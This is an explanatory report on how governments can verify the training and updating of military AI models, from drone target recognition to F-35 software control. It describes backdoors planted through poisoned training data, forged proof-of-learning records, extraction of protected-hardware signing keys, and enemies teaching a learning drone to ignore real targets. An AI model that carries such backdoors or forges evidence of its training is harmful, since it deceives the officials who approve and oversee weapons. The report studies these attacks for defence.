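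An auditor can repeat a single step on one ordinary computer, which does the work of the 48 processors one after another and adds the results in the same order. Judging by the reported speeds, a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100, and the whole run about 2.4 years. Gensyn proposes having many auditors check different steps, which works only if somebody checks every step. An auditor who tested 800 steps at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a single altered step.

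According to Donaghy and colleagues, the method is about five times slower than well-optimised ordinary software, but that figure excludes hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step. With hashing, their figures imply a slowdown of almost seven times. They cite this overhead as a reason for training on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model that scored higher on average in their tests.

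These results come from the company itself, which describes RepOps as proprietary. An armed force would need to inspect the library before relying on it, because a fault or backdoor there would affect the original run and every repeat in the same way.

Arun and colleagues also have a method for settling disputes without repeating the whole run. If the authority pays a contractor and a government laboratory to train the same model and their final hashes differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first stretch of training where they disagree. Both sides repeat that stretch, saving checkpoints more often, and the referee compares again. These rounds continue until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one step, and then to one operation within it. The referee performs only that operation to see who was wrong. If the two sides compare 20 checkpoints in each round,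 each repeats less than 6% of the run. The method catches a cheat as long as at least one side is honest, but the authority has to pay for the training twice.

Srivastava and colleagues instead let each chip add in its own order. The trainer calculates in 64 bits and rounds each intermediate result to 32, which removes most of the resulting differences between chips. Occasionally a result falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip would round up and another down. The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding choices, and the auditor copies them in those close cases.

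This gave exactly the same weights on all three processor types for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million. The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for ResNet-50 took up more than 90 MB per step, or about 7 TB for the full run of roughly 78,000 steps.

A dishonest trainer could try to steer the model by falsifying the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant an arbitrary backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings. The auditor copied only about 20 to 25 choices per step, and each made a tiny difference. This is reassuring but not proof, because the choices add up to well over a million across the ResNet-50 run, and the researchers say the risk needs more study.

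Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees the rounding will always remove the differences between chips. If a difference is too large, an honest contractor could fail the audit.

### Checking selected stretches of a run

Earlier researchers tried to avoid exact repetition. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method of the same name, in which the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which examples it used in between. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and measures the distance between the result and the trainer's next checkpoint. The stretch passes if the distance is below a tolerance δ, which the auditor sets to allow for differences between machines.

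To save time, the auditor repeats only the stretches of training in which the weights moved furthest, on the theory that a forged record will contain some implausibly large jumps. An auditor who repeated two of every eight stretches would do a quarter of the original work. For the drone's 50 MB model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps of an 80,000-step run would require 40 GB of storage.

If the contractor says it trained the model from scratch, the auditor also runs a statistical test to check whether the starting weights look random. Weights from a downloaded model would usually fail. To pass, a contractor that started from a downloaded model would have to invent a training history that led from random weights to the downloaded ones.

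Rui Zhang and other researchers showed how to fake a training record for stolen weights. They chose fake checkpoints along a straight line from a starting point to the stolen weights, with neighbouring checkpoints differing by less than δ, the auditor's tolerance. They then altered the training images so that training on them hardly changed the weights. When the auditor repeats a stretch of training, the weights stay almost where they started, which is close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

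Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included several of the method's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that this attack depended on generous settings. It worked with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, but failed when they cut both by a factor of ten. The auditor should therefore choose these settings rather than leave them to the attacker.

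But Fang and colleagues then devised attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the resources. One attack exploited the rule that the auditor checks the largest changes. An attacker who knows the rule can include some large, genuine steps for the auditor to find and forge the rest. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without understanding training better, because nobody can say exactly how much two genuine runs normally differ. Exact repetition avoids this problem because it allows no difference between runs.

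Proof of training data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023, relies instead on models' tendency to do unusually well for a while on examples they have just seen. The auditor can test a checkpoint on the examples that the record lists for the stretch of training just before it. If the contractor trained on other pictures, the model should show no such improvement on the listed ones.

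According to Srivastava and colleagues, the method resists several known attacks on proof of learning, but it covers only supervised learning and depends on an improvement that may not always occur. Arun and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such methods, but the paper they cite examines only proof of learning. For a weapon, a more serious concern is that a contractor could use all the listed pictures and add a few poisoned ones. Donaghy and colleagues warn that these spot checks could miss a backdoor planted this way.

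Shavit also proposed a broader way in 2023 to check compliance with rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally store a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would later choose some chips, compare their stored hashes with the developer's training record and repeat parts of the run. A contractor would find it harder to invent a training history afterwards, because the chips would already hold hashes from the real run. But inspectors would need to know about all the contractor's chips, and the proposal remains untested on a large run.

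### Evidence that needs no repeat run

Nobody has to repeat a training run if there is proof of what the training computer did. One way to get that proof is to run the training program in a trusted execution environment, the protected processor mode described earlier, and have the hardware sign a report that links the code and data to the finished weights. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) cites tests in which this kind of protection slowed the fine-tuning of Llama 2 language models by less than 10%.

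This takes far less computation than exact repetition, but the TEE.fail attacks described earlier showed that someone with physical access to a machine can steal the key that signs such reports. A contractor that trains a model on its own computers has that access, and it is the party whose honesty is in question. The evidence would be much stronger if the contractor had to train the model on machines in a government building.

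Cryptographic proofs need no trusted hardware. They can cover training as well as single uses of a model, and they can hide the training data from the auditor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use, because a run is long, often involves random choices, and carries the results of each step into the next.

Srivastava and colleagues report that a 2023 system by Garg and colleagues took 72 seconds to produce a 350 MB proof of one pass through the data for logistic regression, a simple method, with about 1,000 weights. Kaizen, from 2024, can handle an image classifier with 10 million weights, close to the size of the drone's model. Srivastava and colleagues report that it took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 pictures, though later papers put the time at about 15 minutes. Even at 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 80,000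 steps would take 2.3 years.

A newer system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proves how well a finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", which could mislead a buyer, because the system does not prove every step of training. Liang, Guo and colleagues consider that impractical for a large language model. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The system could help a buyer check a performance claim without seeing the weights, but a contractor that had trained on undisclosed data could still pass.

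| Method | Largest model shown | Reported cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of arithmetic (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion weights | About 5 times slower, or nearly 7 with hashing | Someone honest repeats every step |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | About 120 million weights | Training 1.2–1.4 times as long, auditing 1.3–1.7 | At least one auditor is honest |
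| Proof of learning | Tens of millions of weights | Stored checkpoints and a partial repeat | Forgeries fall outside the tolerance, which attacks have disproved |
| Proof of training data | At least 120 million weights | Stored checkpoints and extra tests | Models briefly memorise what they have just seen |
| Protected hardware | Llama 2, which has at least 7 billion weights | Under 10% slower | Nobody extracts the chip's key |
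| Cryptographic proof (Kaizen) | 10 million weights | 15–22 minutes per step | The cryptography is sound |

### Large base models and small military additions

A drone programme could already require an exact repeat of the training run. Srivastava and colleagues used single processors to reproduce the full training of ResNet-50, which has about twice as many weights as the drone's model. A government laboratory could do the same for the drone's model if the contractor planned for it before training began, because a record from an ordinary run would not be enough.

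The language model that helps headquarters staff would be much harder to reproduce. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 31 million processor-hours. At the slowdown Gensyn measured, an exact repeat would take more than 150 million, compared with about 32,000 for OPEN-1B. Few organisations have that much computing power, and most of them are AI developers or cloud companies that compete with the model's developer or supply it.

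Secrecy is another obstacle, because an auditor who repeats a run needs the data, code and weights, which are the developer's main commercial secrets. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that if a company fine-tunes a secret model for a customer, their method works only if the company is willing to show the auditor the weights. The military's own data may also be classified, so few outside auditors could see it.

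Repeating only the military's part of the work is more realistic. The developer supplies a finished base model, and the authority records its hash. The contractor then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of military examples. The auditor repeats the fine-tuning from the same base file. Arun and colleagues tested RepOps by fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one processor. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set. RepOps added 126% to the fine-tuning time, so a ten-hour job would take about 23 hours.

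A matching result would show that nobody had slipped extra data or steps into the fine-tuning. It would not show how the developer made the base model, and a backdoor in that model could survive the fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues proposed a "chain of trust", in which any run that starts from an existing model must come with that model's own training record. Most commercial base models would fail this requirement because their developers don't publish such records.

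### Lineage records when nobody can repeat the run

An authority that can't repeat a run can still ask for signed records of each stage. In Atlas, a framework from Intel's research laboratories, a program on the training system reports every change to a dataset or model to a separate transparency service. The service stores records of which organisation performed each stage, in what order, and which files went in and came out. A verifier can compare these records with what should have happened. The researchers tried it on the fine-tuning of two language models, BERT and bge-reranker.

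For the drone, the records might cover collecting and labelling the photographs, training the model, rounding its weights and running the final tests. As with in-toto's records for software, comparing the hashes would reveal if somebody had replaced the labelled photographs between two stages. If the contractor skipped the tests, the record of them would be missing.

The strength of this evidence depends on who or what creates the record. Spoczynski and colleagues note that common tools for tracking training runs usually produce unauthenticated records. If the contractor's engineers type in that the model started from random weights, their signature could help in court, but it doesn't prove the claim. If protected hardware measures the starting weights, the contractor would have to defeat the hardware to lie about them. Atlas uses such hardware but does not cover physical attacks on it, and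 it depends on the transparency service being run honestly.

Lineage records also help after something goes wrong. If investigators find that a photo supplier mislabelled its pictures, the programme office can look up every model trained on them. Without the records, it might have to suspect the whole fleet.

### Faithful copies of poisoned data

Repeating a run confirms that particular data and code produced the weights, but not that the data was sound. Suppose an enemy agent at the labelling company plants the painted-mark backdoor described earlier by adding 200 mislabelled pictures of tanks. The contractor trains on them in good faith and records their hashes. The government laboratory repeats the run with the same pictures and gets the same weights, including the backdoor. Every hash matches, so repeating the run any number of times would not reveal the tampering.

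An attacker may need very few examples. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion weights. The number needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training sets grew.

Donaghy and colleagues argue that an exact audit lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present in a model, but that seems too strong. Their data comes from a collection of 332 million documents, which would take a person more than ten years to read at one per second without a break. The audit can rule out undisclosed data, so investigators have a fixed set of files to search. They still have to recognise the poisoned files, and a mislabelled picture of a tank may look like an honest mistake.

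## Changing or learning models after approval

Hashes, signatures and repeated training runs all link a drone to one fixed set of weights. Few programmes can keep the same weights for long, because the seasons change and enemies find new ways to camouflage their tanks. Each time the weights change, officials must decide whether their earlier approval still covers the drone. If the drone changes its own weights in flight, it may attack something before officials can decide.

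### The directive's rules on modified weapons

The Department of Defense directive requires some modified versions of an approved autonomous weapon to go through both stages of senior approval again. This applies when the new version's algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the original, so that the weapon falls outside what the reviewers approved.

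The directive defines neither "substantially" nor "algorithms". A supplier could argue that retraining doesn't change the algorithm, since the program still does the same arithmetic with different numbers. That reading would exempt almost every change to a recognition model. The drafters probably didn't intend it, but the text doesn't rule it out.

The service that owns the weapon first judges whether a change requires a new review. It can consult a departmental working group but doesn't have to. Under the directive, department guidance must require a service to document any decision that a weapon belongs to an exempt category, such as weapons whose operators choose every target. The directive has no similar requirement for a decision that a change is too small to need a new review, so an investigator might later find no record of the reasoning.

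Smaller changes still need testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers have to check that each change has not weakened critical safety features. They also check whether it adds an operating state, such as searching, tracking or attacking, that the weapon did not have before. Suppose an update lets a drone circle when it loses a target and attack if the target reappears. Circling is a new state, so the Pentagon's test director can order tests of how the drone behaves in it. The update also adds a transition from circling to attacking, and a change to the transitions between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

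New weights usually add no states or routes between them. The model retrained for snow still searches, tracks and attacks as the old one did, but it recognises different objects. Testers would have to catch that difference under the directive's looser instruction to identify "other relevant changes".

Any official who conducts the senior review can ask the deputy secretary to waive it for urgent military need. Even with a waiver, a modified weapon still appears to need testing and a legal review.

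### Any change or a substantial change

A hash comparison detects any change to a file, but the directive's test is whether a change is substantial. The two tests can give opposite results, as the table shows for an autonomous version of the drone that officials approved for use in deserts.

| Event | Do the hashes match? | Is a new senior review due? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer changes the last digit of one weight | No | Almost certainly not |
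| The supplier retrains the model to recognise vehicles in snow | No | Probably, if the drone will now fly in snow |
| A unit adds fuel lorries to the target library | No | Probably |
| A command sends unchanged drones to the Arctic | Yes | Arguably |
| The enemy starts to use inflatable tanks | Yes | Arguably |

The last two cases are arguable because the rule covers "modified versions" of a weapon, and nobody has modified these drones. Commanders must still use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval, so sending desert drones to the Arctic could breach the directive even if no new review is required.

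The manifest could list the approved regions and seasons alongside the hashes. The drone could then refuse to arm outside them if it had a trustworthy position and date. It would have no similar way to detect that the enemy had started using inflatable decoy tanks.

### The demand for rapid changes

The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and senior officials to verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is partly for safety. If drones in service start to mistake buses for tanks, the programme needs to replace the weights within days. But the same update system could deliver a badly tested model just as quickly.

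Pentagon leaders argue for speed mainly because warfare is changing fast. When Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons on 30 September, he said that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). In January he had argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. In an October letter on Project Agincourt, Hegseth's programme to speed up the adoption of robotic weapons, Owen West and Max Strasiser describe the goal as "a system built to adapt at scale" (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). The department also wants new commercial AI models on its networks within 30 days of release.

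The US Navy has reason to update its models often, because its underwater drones use AI to pick out mines in sonar images and the seabed looks different from place to place. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has described cutting the time to update these models from about six months to days. The Army has adapted its target-recognition software for drones with help from soldiers in an operational unit, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The Army plans a live flight test in Arizona.

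Striveworks (2026), a Texas company, claimed in an April press release that it had delivered retrained models to several Navy vessels within hours, with a full record of the data behind them. The release gives no accuracy figures and mentions no independent test. In all these cases, engineers or their software seem to retrain the models and send out new versions, so an authority could still test and sign each one.

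### A drone that learns in flight

On-platform learning removes that opportunity, because the fielded system changes its weights using its own data. There seems to be no public record of an American attack drone that does this. The directive has no separate rule for on-platform learning, but the update that President Trump ordered in June could add one. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the new version must account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities.

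A toy model with two weights shows the effect of a single update. The number x₁ measures how clearly an object shows a gun barrel and x₂ how clearly it shows tracks. The model's score for "tank" is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)),

and both approved weights are 1. After each object, the drone adjusts each weight by

0.1 × (y − s) × x,

where y is 1 if the object was a tank and 0 if it wasn't.

Drone A detects a tank whose tracks are buried in snow, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The model scores it 0.731, which is too low for a tank, so the drone raises w₁ by 0.027. Drone B detects a bulldozer, which has tracks but no barrel. The model also scores it 0.731, which is too high, so the drone lowers w₂ by 0.073. Both drones then detect a new object for which x₁ and x₂ are both 1.09.

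| Weights | w₁ | w₂ | Score for the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.898 |
| Drone A | 1.027 | 1.000 | 0.901 |
| Drone B | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.891 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.90, drone A marks the object as a target, but drone B and the approved model don't. The two drones' weights no longer match the approved hash or each other. If 1,000 drones each updated their weights after each of 20 flights, the fleet could go through 20,000 versions, far more than testers could examine at any test range.

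Learning also disrupts the start-up checks. At its next start, drone A would compare its new weights with the manifest and refuse to load them. A security chip would withhold any key sealed to the old measurements, and a remote verifier would have no reference value for the new ones. The engineers would have to relax all three checks, which could make it easier for an enemy to load altered weights.

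The drone also needs the right answer, y, which often nobody can supply. An operator might confirm some labels. Without one, the drone could treat its most confident labels as correct, but training on a confident mistake would reinforce it. A model can also lose old skills as it gains new ones, so a month over snow might make it worse at recognising tanks in a desert.

An enemy could exploit this learning without breaking into the drone. For example, it might teach the drone to ignore real guns by repeatedly parking them among farm machinery. Internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in a similar way in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day as a result. The White House's June memorandum calls for AI systems that are protected from unauthorised interference, according to Edwards (2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Signature checks can't provide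 that protection here, because the approved learning program makes the harmful changes itself.

### Freezing the weights

If the drone can't change its weights, all the checks described so far keep working. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes this approach in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, which covers models that finish learning before approval but not those that learn in operation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

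A model with frozen weights may still perform worse as its surroundings change, even though every hash still matches. Some systems also adapt without changing their weights. For example, a language model that saves notes from one session and reads them in the next can behave differently each day. Those notes affect its behaviour as much as any settings file, so the system should either delete them at each start or include them in its attestation report.

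### Learning between missions

The drones could instead bring their pictures back to base. Engineers would label them, retrain the model and test it, and the authority would sign the result as release 43. Every drone would then carry a tested, approved version and could benefit from what any one drone had seen. An attack drone that explodes on its target cannot bring its pictures back, so most of them would have to come from reconnaissance drones or over a radio link.

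Once retraining takes only hours, testing becomes the slowest step. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs on fewer than 1% of a certain kind of picture, testers need about 300 random examples with no errors, by the same arithmetic as for sampling a weights file. For an error rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. They also need new pictures from time to time, because if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes on the same 3,000, the result becomes weaker evidence of how the model performs on others.

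Frequent releases also increase the overall risk of a fault. If each release has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year of weekly releases is 1 − 0.99^52, or 41%. But each fault might last only a week, and an old model kept in service may be getting worse. The best interval between releases depends on how fast the enemy and the landscape are changing, so it will probably differ between a mine-hunting drone and one that attacks vehicles.

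### Approving the method and its limits

Since the end of 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes to a medical device in advance, by authorising a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the manufacturer describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. If an update fails the plan's tests, the manufacturer shouldn't release it, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

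A plan can include automatic updates, and updates that differ between hospitals, so it offers a model for approving a drone's learning program along with limits on what the program may change. But doctors can often find out later whether a scan really showed a tumour, while the military may never learn whether the vehicle a drone hit was a tank. Enemies also have good reason to deceive a drone, whereas patients don't try to fool a scanner.

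An authority that approved the drone's learning program could still verify the program, the starting weights and the limits against hashes listed in the manifest. The drone would keep the approved weights unchanged and store what it learned in a small separate file, much as LoRA does. The hash of the approved weights would still match, and a technician could return the drone to its approved state by deleting the small file.

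The drone could also log every picture and label that it learned from, and add each one to a running hash, as a TPM does with start-up measurements.

An auditor with the log could start from the approved weights, repeat the updates, and check that the result matches the drone's current file. This is much easier than repeating a full training run, because it might involve only a few hundred small steps on one type of processor. A match would show that the drone had followed the approved method, but not that what it learned was good.

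Limits on the size of each change offer less protection than they appear to. In the toy model, changing one weight by less than 3% was enough to create a new target. It would be better to limit changes in the model's behaviour. Before accepting an update, the drone could run the new model on 300 stored pictures, which would take 30 seconds at ten a second, and reject the update if the model did worse on them. This test would catch broad damage but not mistakes about things the pictures don't show, and an enemy who captured the drone might be able to read the test.

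### A frozen guard around a learning model

Engineers can instead let one component learn and place a simpler, frozen component between it and the weapon. In tests reported in 2024, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA let AI fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which was acceptable because safety pilots on board could take over from the AI. An attack drone has no pilot on board, so its safeguard has to be software or a circuit.

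A frozen guard can easily enforce a search area, a time limit or a maximum number of attacks. It can't tell a tank from a tractor unless it has a recognition model of its own. The guard could therefore run the approved model alongside the learning one and allow an attack only if

s_learning ≥ 0.90 and s_approved ≥ 0.70.

However much the first model changes, the drone can never mark an object that the approved model scores below 0.70. Before the drone is fielded, testers can measure this outer limit by running the approved model alone at a threshold of 0.70.

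With the limit at 0.70, the guard would let through the tractor under a tarpaulin, which scored 0.84 on the approved model, and only the learning model could reject it. Raising the limit to 0.85 would block the tractor, but it would also block any snow-covered tank that the approved model scored at 0.80, and recognising such tanks is the reason for learning. The guard also can't stop the learning model from missing real tanks.

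| Approach | What a check can still establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | The drone runs exactly what officials approved | Whether the model still suits its surroundings |
| Central retraining between missions | The drone runs a tested release | Whether the tests kept pace with the changes |
| Approved learning method | The program, starting weights and limits match, and the log explains the current weights | How the current model behaves |
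| Frozen guard | The guard matches, and its limits hold whatever the other model learns | How the drone behaves within those limits |

For a weapon that chooses its own targets, central retraining seems the best of these, because officials can test every set of weights before a drone uses it. A guard is still worth adding, since it also limits the harm from a bad release. On-platform learning is easier to justify for functions such as steering in strong wind or choosing a radio frequency, if the hardware isolates them from the targeting software.

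### Positions on learning weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A drone that freely rewrote its own targeting model would probably fall under such a ban. A drone with a frozen guard would be less likely to, because testers can predict the outer limit of what it will attack, but its behaviour within that limit might still be too hard to predict.

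British policy allows for systems that learn but requires continued testing. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), implements the ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which calls for regular review and testing of a system's reliability, particularly as it learns and evolves or moves to a new setting. That principle is less precise than the American list of differences that lead to a new review, but it expressly covers a system that changes itself.

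States have also been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts circulated in 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context, with limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. The negotiating group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. A frozen guard can enforce limits on area and duration while the weights change. Limits on targets are harder to enforce because they depend on recognising the targets correctly.

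### Monitoring after deployment

Every approach except a permanent freeze depends on someone noticing when a model needs to change, and even a frozen model needs monitoring. In 2022, GAO expected the Pentagon's AI to improve after deployment as it processed more data, but warned that someone must continuously check that the new data wasn't making it worse (HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*). The directive's monitoring rules require the owning service to detect when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for more tests.

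Monitoring is still an immature field. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, a March 2026 NIST report identified obstacles including the difficulty of detecting a gradual loss of performance, scattered logs, a lack of accepted standards and too few specialists. A drone unit also often can't find out afterwards whether the model was right.

The best public evidence on Pentagon practice is the survey in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. GAO examined projects that included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Ten respondents, each from a different part of the department, answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know about monitoring at that stage (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight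 Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's "Responsible AI" tenets, a set of six priorities from 2021 that includes monitoring.

GAO cautioned that the sample can't show how common these answers are across the department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more. The answers were also more than a year old when GAO published them. "Don't know" may mean that an early project had not yet made a plan. The seven positive answers are also limited evidence, because monitoring outputs would not reveal an unapproved model that performed as well as the approved one.

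The tenets have less force than the weapons directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, called the document that set them out a memo, not a department instruction, KJZZ reported. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they faced during the gap. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

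## What F-35 buyers can verify about software they do not control

A country that buys its weapons abroad may have to accept whatever software the supplier signs, while an armed force that controls its own software can decide which files to approve and load. The F-35, an American stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, is probably the best-documented example of this dependence. Twenty countries have joined the programme, and some of them have argued with the US government about the jet's software for two decades. The detailed security design remains classified, but these disputes have revealed a good deal about who controls what.

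### Three layers of software and data

The flight and mission software runs on the aircraft's own computers. It has at least 8 million lines of code and combines sensor readings, manages electronic warfare and controls the weapons. Lockheed Martin develops it, and Britain's BAE Systems wrote parts of it, according to The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026). The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office manages releases for every country that flies the jet. An operational test team is supposed to fly each version before it reaches squadrons. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report from the Pentagon's test office, records that British and Australian testers joined this team in the 2024 fiscal year. Flying a version shows them how it behaves but does not show them its code.

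Mission data files set which threats the jet searches for and when, much like the drone's target library. A laboratory writes them for a particular country and region. The crew loads them from a portable hard drive before take-off, according to Australia's defence minister (quoted in The Diplomat, 2020). Buyers have more influence over this layer than over any other, although they exercise it in the United States.

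The logistics system tracks each aircraft's parts, maintenance and software configuration, and carries software updates and mission plans. The programme is gradually replacing the original system, ALIS, with ODIN. In ALIS, each squadron's computers connect to a hub for their country, which connects to a central system and on to Lockheed Martin's global support network. Buyers can filter some of what they send. In 2019 an Italian wing commander said Italy would soon receive tools for choosing which information left the country, according to The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026). Filtering outgoing data does not let Italy check what an incoming update contains.

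Public documents contain little about who signs each layer. The Aviationist argues that the jet accepts only software signed with keys its operators don't hold, but infers this from general practice in military avionics. The F-35 Joint Program Office's *Presolicitation Notice of Intent to Sole Source* (2026), published on 6 May, offers a firmer clue. The office wants to update the jet's In-Line File Encryption Device (IFED) with quantum-resistant methods for verifying "all signed code inside of the IFED equipment". Defence Blog's *Pentagon prepares F-35 for quantum computing threat* (2026) describes the device as the gatekeeper for the whole aircraft's software, which goes beyond the notice.

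The notice also requires that technicians be able to install the update without opening the device. At least part of the signature check must therefore be in replaceable software, so whoever can authorise an update can change what the device accepts. The programme office considers only Lockheed Martin qualified to do the work.

### From Britain's demand to shared laboratories

Britain was the only foreign partner at the programme's highest level, and it wanted the jet's source code. It threatened to cancel plans to buy as many as 138 aircraft if it could not maintain and upgrade them without American involvement, according to *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes* (Wolf, 2009). In 2006 George W. Bush and Tony Blair agreed that Britain could operate, upgrade and maintain the jet and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it. The sentence setting out this agreement, reproduced in *Joint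 Strike Fighter Systems*, doesn't mention source code. By December, Britain was considering a "Plan B" based on more Eurofighter Typhoons, according to *U.S. Refuses to Hand Over Fighter Source Code to UK*, a post by orbitalia on the technology site Slashdot.

In February 2009 the programme's head, Major General Charles Davis, ruled out letting buyers customise the electronic-warfare software (Deep Blue Horizon's *JSF Secrets to Stay Secret* (2009)). That November Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code (Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*). Two weeks later, according to Jones (2009), Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to keep receiving it. Both statements could be true if Britain had settled for less than the full code, but the terms of the 2006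 agreement are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Schreiber said that the United States would instead set up a "reprogramming facility" to develop the software and send new versions to everyone flying the jet (GCAC News (2009)). The partner laboratories that later opened at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida have the narrower job of producing mission data. Britain and Australia split the cost of their laboratory equally, and it has produced files since June 2018, according to AIN's *UK/Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). Canada left the project after its 2015 election and has since rejoined. Norway and Italy's laboratory received formal acceptance in September 2021, four years after the first Italian arrived at Eglin.

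The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, a US Air Force page about the unit that runs this work, gives the staffing.

| Laboratory | Buyers' staff | US staff |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Australia and Canada | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway and Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| All other buyers | None listed | 40 |

The buyers pay the full cost, but American rules reserve certain tasks for US citizens, and American policy bars the buyers from testing independently outside the continental United States. A British officer can help write and test the threat library that British jets carry, while the Netherlands, Japan and Poland appear to depend on American staff for theirs.

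### What Israel's arrangement permits

Israel is the only buyer known to have negotiated broader rights. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* says Israel can install software developed in Israel, fly its jets without the ALIS/ODIN network and carry out major maintenance itself. The Aviationist says Israel has consent for only "certain elements" of its version. Israel still needs parts from abroad, and the Air Force page lists it among the countries the mission data unit supports.

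No public source shows that Israel can read or rebuild the American flight software. Israeli engineers can link their own programs to code they have reviewed, but the layers underneath may be as closed to them as to anyone else. It is also unclear how the jet authenticates Israeli software. Israel may hold a key that the jet accepts, or an American office may sign the software on Israel's behalf, in which case Israel would need American cooperation for every new version.

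### The "kill switch" controversy

In early March 2025, soon after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether it could also switch off its allies' F-35s. The rumour was already circulating, but it gained credibility when the German tabloid Bild quoted Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the defence electronics company Hensoldt. He said a kill switch was "more than just a rumour" but offered no public evidence.

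Belgium's chief of defence said on 5 March that he had "no indication that this is possible". Two days later the Swiss defence ministry went further and said nobody could block the jets remotely. Lockheed Martin pointed journalists to both statements. On 18 March the programme office said "There is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. By then Canada and Portugal were reconsidering the F-35, though neither had mentioned a kill switch, Gizmodo noted.

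These denials are not four independent findings. None of the governments published an inspection of the jet's software. On 24 March the Dutch government told parliament that it knew of no kill switch and cited the programme office's assurance (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp* (2025)). In the same answers it said it did not have the source code for all its American weapons.

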